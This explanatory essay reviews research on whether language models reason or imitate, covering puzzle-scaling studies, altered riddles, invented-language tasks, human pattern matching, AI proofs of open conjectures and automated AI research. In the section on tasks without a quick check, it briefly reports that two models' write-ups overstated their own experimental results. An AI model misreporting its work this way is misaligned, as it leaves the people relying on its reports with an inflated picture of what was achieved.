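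The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones failed in much the same way as the smaller ones. This does not refute the view that scale produces general rules, because its defenders expect those rules to come from varied data as well as size. Training on only three pairs of operations gives a large model little more basis than a small one for learning that operations combine freely. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, two larger models already trained on ordinary text, showed similar trends after further training on the letter problems. They are closer to the models people care about, although the extra training may itself have taught them to repeat a few fixed patterns. The models quickly learned to handle the missing kind of problem when it made up only about 15 in every 100,000 training examples.

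### Towers of Hanoi and river crossings

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

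"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Reasoning brought little benefit on small puzzles and helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Close to that point the models began to reason less, although most were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution procedure did not help, even though they then only had to carry it out.

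*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, points out a serious mistake in how Shojaee and colleagues used another of the puzzles. In this puzzle, pairs made up of a person and their bodyguard cross a river by boat, and nobody may be with someone else's bodyguard unless their own is there. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat even for six or more pairs, which is impossible to solve, and counted the models' answers as failures.

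Lawsen's other main objection is that long solutions exceed the models' output limits. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models usually wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. Such a program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

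A model could also know the rule and still fail through occasional mistakes. If it gets one move in a hundred wrong, it completes the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time (0.99³¹), the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. That would look like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally reliable on every move. However, a constant error rate cannot explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve.

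*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length was not the only problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

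On river crossings that had a solution, the same model succeeded with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. Its hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-seat boat. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution repeats a simple routine for about 200 moves. No such routine works with three seats, so the model had more trouble finding an unusual sequence than writing a long one. Shojaee and colleagues had suggested that larger river puzzles are scarce on the web, which would also make them hard for a system that relies on remembered solutions.

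### Riddles with the trick removed

One way to test reasoning is to change a familiar question so that the remembered answer is wrong. In one well-known riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed this so that only five people take an egg, and the remaining egg needs no explanation. They made 30 pairs of original and changed riddles and gave them to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 people, who each answered six questions.

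The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. People answered 50.5% of the originals correctly and 80.5% of the altered ones. When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always looked for a trick that was no longer there. To test the models' memory, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest.

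| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, because it used the remembered riddle as a shortcut. Anthropic's larger model, Opus, remembered far more of the riddles than Haiku and did much worse on the altered ones, which is evidence against the expectation that larger models rely less on shortcuts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Opus and still answered most of the altered ones correctly, so remembering a riddle does not make the error inevitable.

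The main objection is that no model used its extended reasoning mode. Each had to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the experiment tested first responses more than reasoning. It might also be reasonable for a model to treat a question as a misquoted famous riddle. Fascendini and colleagues reply that a model that guesses from a question's form has still not examined its content. They accepted more answers as correct than they had planned before the study, but the pattern was the same under the original, stricter rule.

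Tests of whether models can follow other people's beliefs have had a similar problem. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 matched or beat people on established tests, which its training data probably contained. When other researchers wrote new tests, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people, though still above chance. Memorization may have inflated its scores on the established tests, but it cannot fully explain its performance on the new ones.

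### Instructions that go against familiar patterns

The riddle study used problems that models had seen before. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages whose correct sentences look unlike ordinary text, and gave no examples of the output they wanted. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode, OLMo 2 and a version of Llama 3 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 50 times under each rule.

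One test used letter pairs that are rare in English. Two prompts listed the same pairs, but one asked for an ordinary English story, while the other described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only repeated unusual text from their prompts, the two stories would contain similar numbers of rare pairs. In GPT-4o's typical story, rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs with the first prompt and 57% with the second. Llama was the only model that did not show a clear difference between the two prompts.

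Translation between two invented languages was harder. In the first language, the verb ending "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copies the ending turns "walked" into "will walk". The task combined about 15 such rules. All five set-ups produced answers that were closer to the correct translation than random strings were. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text and found no sign of the tasks.

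The hardest version replaced letters with digits and punctuation, so that a correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen typically scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is a match with the answer key, and it sometimes matched the key exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. The models could follow rules that conflicted with familiar patterns, but most lost this ability as the symbols became less familiar.

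The study is good evidence against the idea that language models only track which symbols tend to appear together. Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim to have shown reasoning, and a critic who thinks the models rely on shortcuts can accept their result, since a shortcut can be quite abstract. The prompts also stated every rule, but a system in unfamiliar conditions often has to infer the rule. Still, combining 15 newly described rules is well beyond the letter models, which could not combine two operations they had already learned. This is a reason not to judge large language models by small ones trained on a single kind of problem.

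### Pattern matching in people

When an irrelevant change to a question changes a model's answer, critics often treat this as a sign of pattern matching. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that people's everyday reasoning has the same weakness. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes with a choice of two endings. In one, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. The painting is still north of Ali, but many people chose south. People did better when a distant city replaced the painting, although turning around doesn't change the city's direction either.

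People chose the right ending 71% of the time, and open models tended to have trouble with the same kinds of question. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they later saw the same questions again, so carelessness does not explain most of the errors. The most capable models made fewer errors, with GPT-5.2 scoring 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, and their answers were less like people's.

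Studdiford and Lupyan then examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in a scene, such as north or south, and others mainly to details that should not matter, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. In Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, switching off the heads sensitive to irrelevant details made the model's answers much less like people's. Switching off the heads sensitive to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. This pattern held on average across the 15 open models they examined this way.

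This does not show that human brains work in the same way, because two different processes can produce similar errors. Some of the supposed errors may also be reasonable interpretations. In one scene, coffee is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. Most people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% gave that answer. Nearly all of them probably knew how stew cools, but they may have assumed that Ali was heating the stew because the writer mentioned a stove. The paper also gives the number of models inconsistently, as 46 in the results and 25 in part of the methods.

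The study nevertheless weakens the common argument that a system does not really reason if irrelevant details affect its answers. By that standard, people often do not really reason either. This does not make people and models equivalent, since they tended to make opposite errors in the riddle study. Models answered altered riddles as if they contained tricks when they had none, while people often took the real riddles too literally.

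### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test of whether a model can go beyond its examples, because its training data cannot contain a solution that nobody has found. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as splitting a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between them. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody has a fast method. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

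On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture compares two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products when written out in full, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications, so the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson described both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Like the Unique Games proof, they come with versions that the program Lean can check.

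As with the harder ARC puzzles, trying every possibility would not work, because a 50-step proof with 100 possible moves at each step gives 10¹⁰⁰ sequences. A sceptic might still call this brute force, since a computer can try many ideas and keep whichever one passes the check, but the check only rejects invalid steps and doesn't show whether a valid step leads anywhere useful.

Test-time computation helps only when a model's suggestions are already good. If the model picks a useful step 90% of the time, it needs about 200 attempts on average to get all 50 steps of a proof right (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), which is easy for a computer. At 50%, it would need about a quadrillion. A model that finds a long proof must therefore have learned a great deal about which steps are promising. A Lean version guarantees that the proof is correct, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed first.

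The proofs rule out the simplest form of the imitation argument, that language models can only reproduce solutions they have read. A critic can still say that the models recombined known techniques, but human mathematicians often do that too, and Moshkovitz's judgment is evidence against the critic's claim in the case of Unique Games. The proofs are weaker evidence that the models reason reliably, because when a checker rejects every mistake, a system with an uneven understanding of the subject can still produce a perfect proof, though such a system needs more attempts.

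Many mathematicians object to treating such results as the goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), published a few weeks before the Unique Games proof, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks harms mathematics. Their complaint is about the purpose of mathematics and does not depend on whether the models understand anything, since a machine could understand its own proof and still leave mathematicians unable to follow it.

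### Tasks without a quick check

Research outside mathematics rarely has anything like Lean. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

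Critics can reasonably cite this as a failure to go beyond known methods. But Epoch AI set a demanding target by choosing a method that had already succeeded, since most researchers' ideas fail. A fairer comparison would give the same budget to people who had not seen the method. The task had a measurable result, so the absence of any check cannot explain the failure. But experiments take time and money, whereas a proof checker can quickly and cheaply reject thousands of bad attempts.

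In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Training probably explains part of the gap. A program that checks proofs can reward a model for millions of correct proofs without human help, but somebody has to judge whether a business plan or a research proposal is good, and that judgment may be slow or wrong.

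Such a gap could arise because models have poorer concepts in open-ended fields, as critics would expect, or because their concepts are about as good everywhere but a checker lets them discard their mistakes in mathematics. Researchers could test this by giving a model new mathematical problems with one attempt at each and no checker. If it did little better than on open-ended work of similar difficulty, the checker would explain most of the gap. If it still did much better, the model would have learned more about mathematics than about the other fields.
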